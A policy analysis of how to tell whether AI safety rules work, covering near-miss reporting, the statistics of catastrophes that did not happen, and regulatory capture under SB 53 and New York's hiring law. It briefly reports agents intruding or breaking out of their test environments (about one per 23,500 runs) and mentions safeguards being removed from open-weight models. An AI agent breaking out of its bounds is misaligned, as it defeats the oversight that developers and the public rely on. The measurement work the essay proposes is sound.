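The result assumes that all companies obey the rule, that the creator moves first and can predict the adapter's response, and that the adapter never makes the model less safe. Real adapters sometimes do make models less safe, for example by removing safeguards from an open-weight model. The most important assumption is that customers pay more for safer products. Otherwise, the creator would add little safety voluntarily and would have little to cut in response to a weak rule. The effect is therefore more likely for faults that customers notice, such as bad medical advice, than for catastrophes that mostly hurt other people.

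Nobody has shown that a real AI rule has backfired in this way. But New York's hiring law is similar in that it puts duties on employers and none on the companies that develop the software. It sets no minimum standard, so it gives developers little reason to make their tools fairer. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem in principle by regulating both the creators of general-purpose models and the companies that build high-risk products on them, although only the creators' duties apply so far.

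### Catastrophes that did not happen

It is much harder to tell whether a rule has prevented a catastrophe. Suppose a law cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent. The law would be extremely valuable, but five years without a catastrophe would be 95 per cent likely with it (0.99⁵) and 90 per cent likely without it (0.98⁵), so five such years would be almost no evidence that the law worked. If the risk stayed at 2 per cent, we would have to wait about 150 years to be 95 per cent sure of seeing even one catastrophe, and AI will not stay the same for that long.

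Comparing places doesn't help much either. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, but developers sell the same models in Texas. If California's law makes a model safer, Texans benefit too, and a disaster caused by the model could happen anywhere.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes and therefore more informative. Anthropic, for example, found about one intrusion per 23,500 test runs in its own records. If every developer published such a rate for each new model, outsiders could see whether agents were breaking out less often. The developers would have to search their records in the same way, since Anthropic's first search missed an incident. Counts of reports are less useful without the number of runs, because they can rise when agents become more dangerous, when people use them more, or when companies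 become more honest.

LawAI wants developers to report near misses and keep the evidence for five years. It also wants California to be able to compel testimony and examine the systems involved, and suggests protecting companies from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do. That protection would probably produce more reports, but it could also let a careless company escape punishment by reporting the incident.

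Three other kinds of data would help to show whether safety rules change anything:

- how long skilled testers need to get around each new model's safeguards, using the same methods every time
- how many serious flaws testers report before a release, and how many the developer fixes
- what developers did before and after a duty took effect, compared with developers below its threshold

This evidence could show that dangerous failures were becoming rarer or harder to cause, as one would expect if a law worked, but it would not prove that the law had prevented a particular disaster.

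### Captured, new, underfunded or badly designed

A weak rule is not necessarily a captured one. The explanations are easier to tell apart by what happens once the weakness becomes known.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Where it seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is new | Investigations lead to decisions without any change in the law | The EU's duties for general-purpose models |
| The regulator lacks money or skill | More staff find more violations | Partly New York City's hiring law |
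| The rule is badly designed | More staff change little, but an amendment helps | New York's law again, and incident reporting under SB 53 |
| Industry has captured the rule | Companies resist the repair and succeed | Not proven for any of these |

New York City is now running a rough version of this test. If its better-funded department gets many more employers to publish audits, lack of resources was a large part of the problem. If employers keep deciding that the law does not apply to them, the problem is the narrow definition. The city wrote that definition over two rounds of public comment, so researchers could compare the drafts with what employers asked for to study how it became so narrow.

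In California, the gap in SB 53 is now public, the law's author regrets it, and the governor has asked for a fix. OpenAI has called for common global standards for reporting incidents, so opposing a broader definition would be awkward for it. If developers accept the change, the gap was probably a drafting mistake or a compromise that later became outdated. If they lobby against the change and legislators drop it from the bill, capture will be a much better explanation than it is today.
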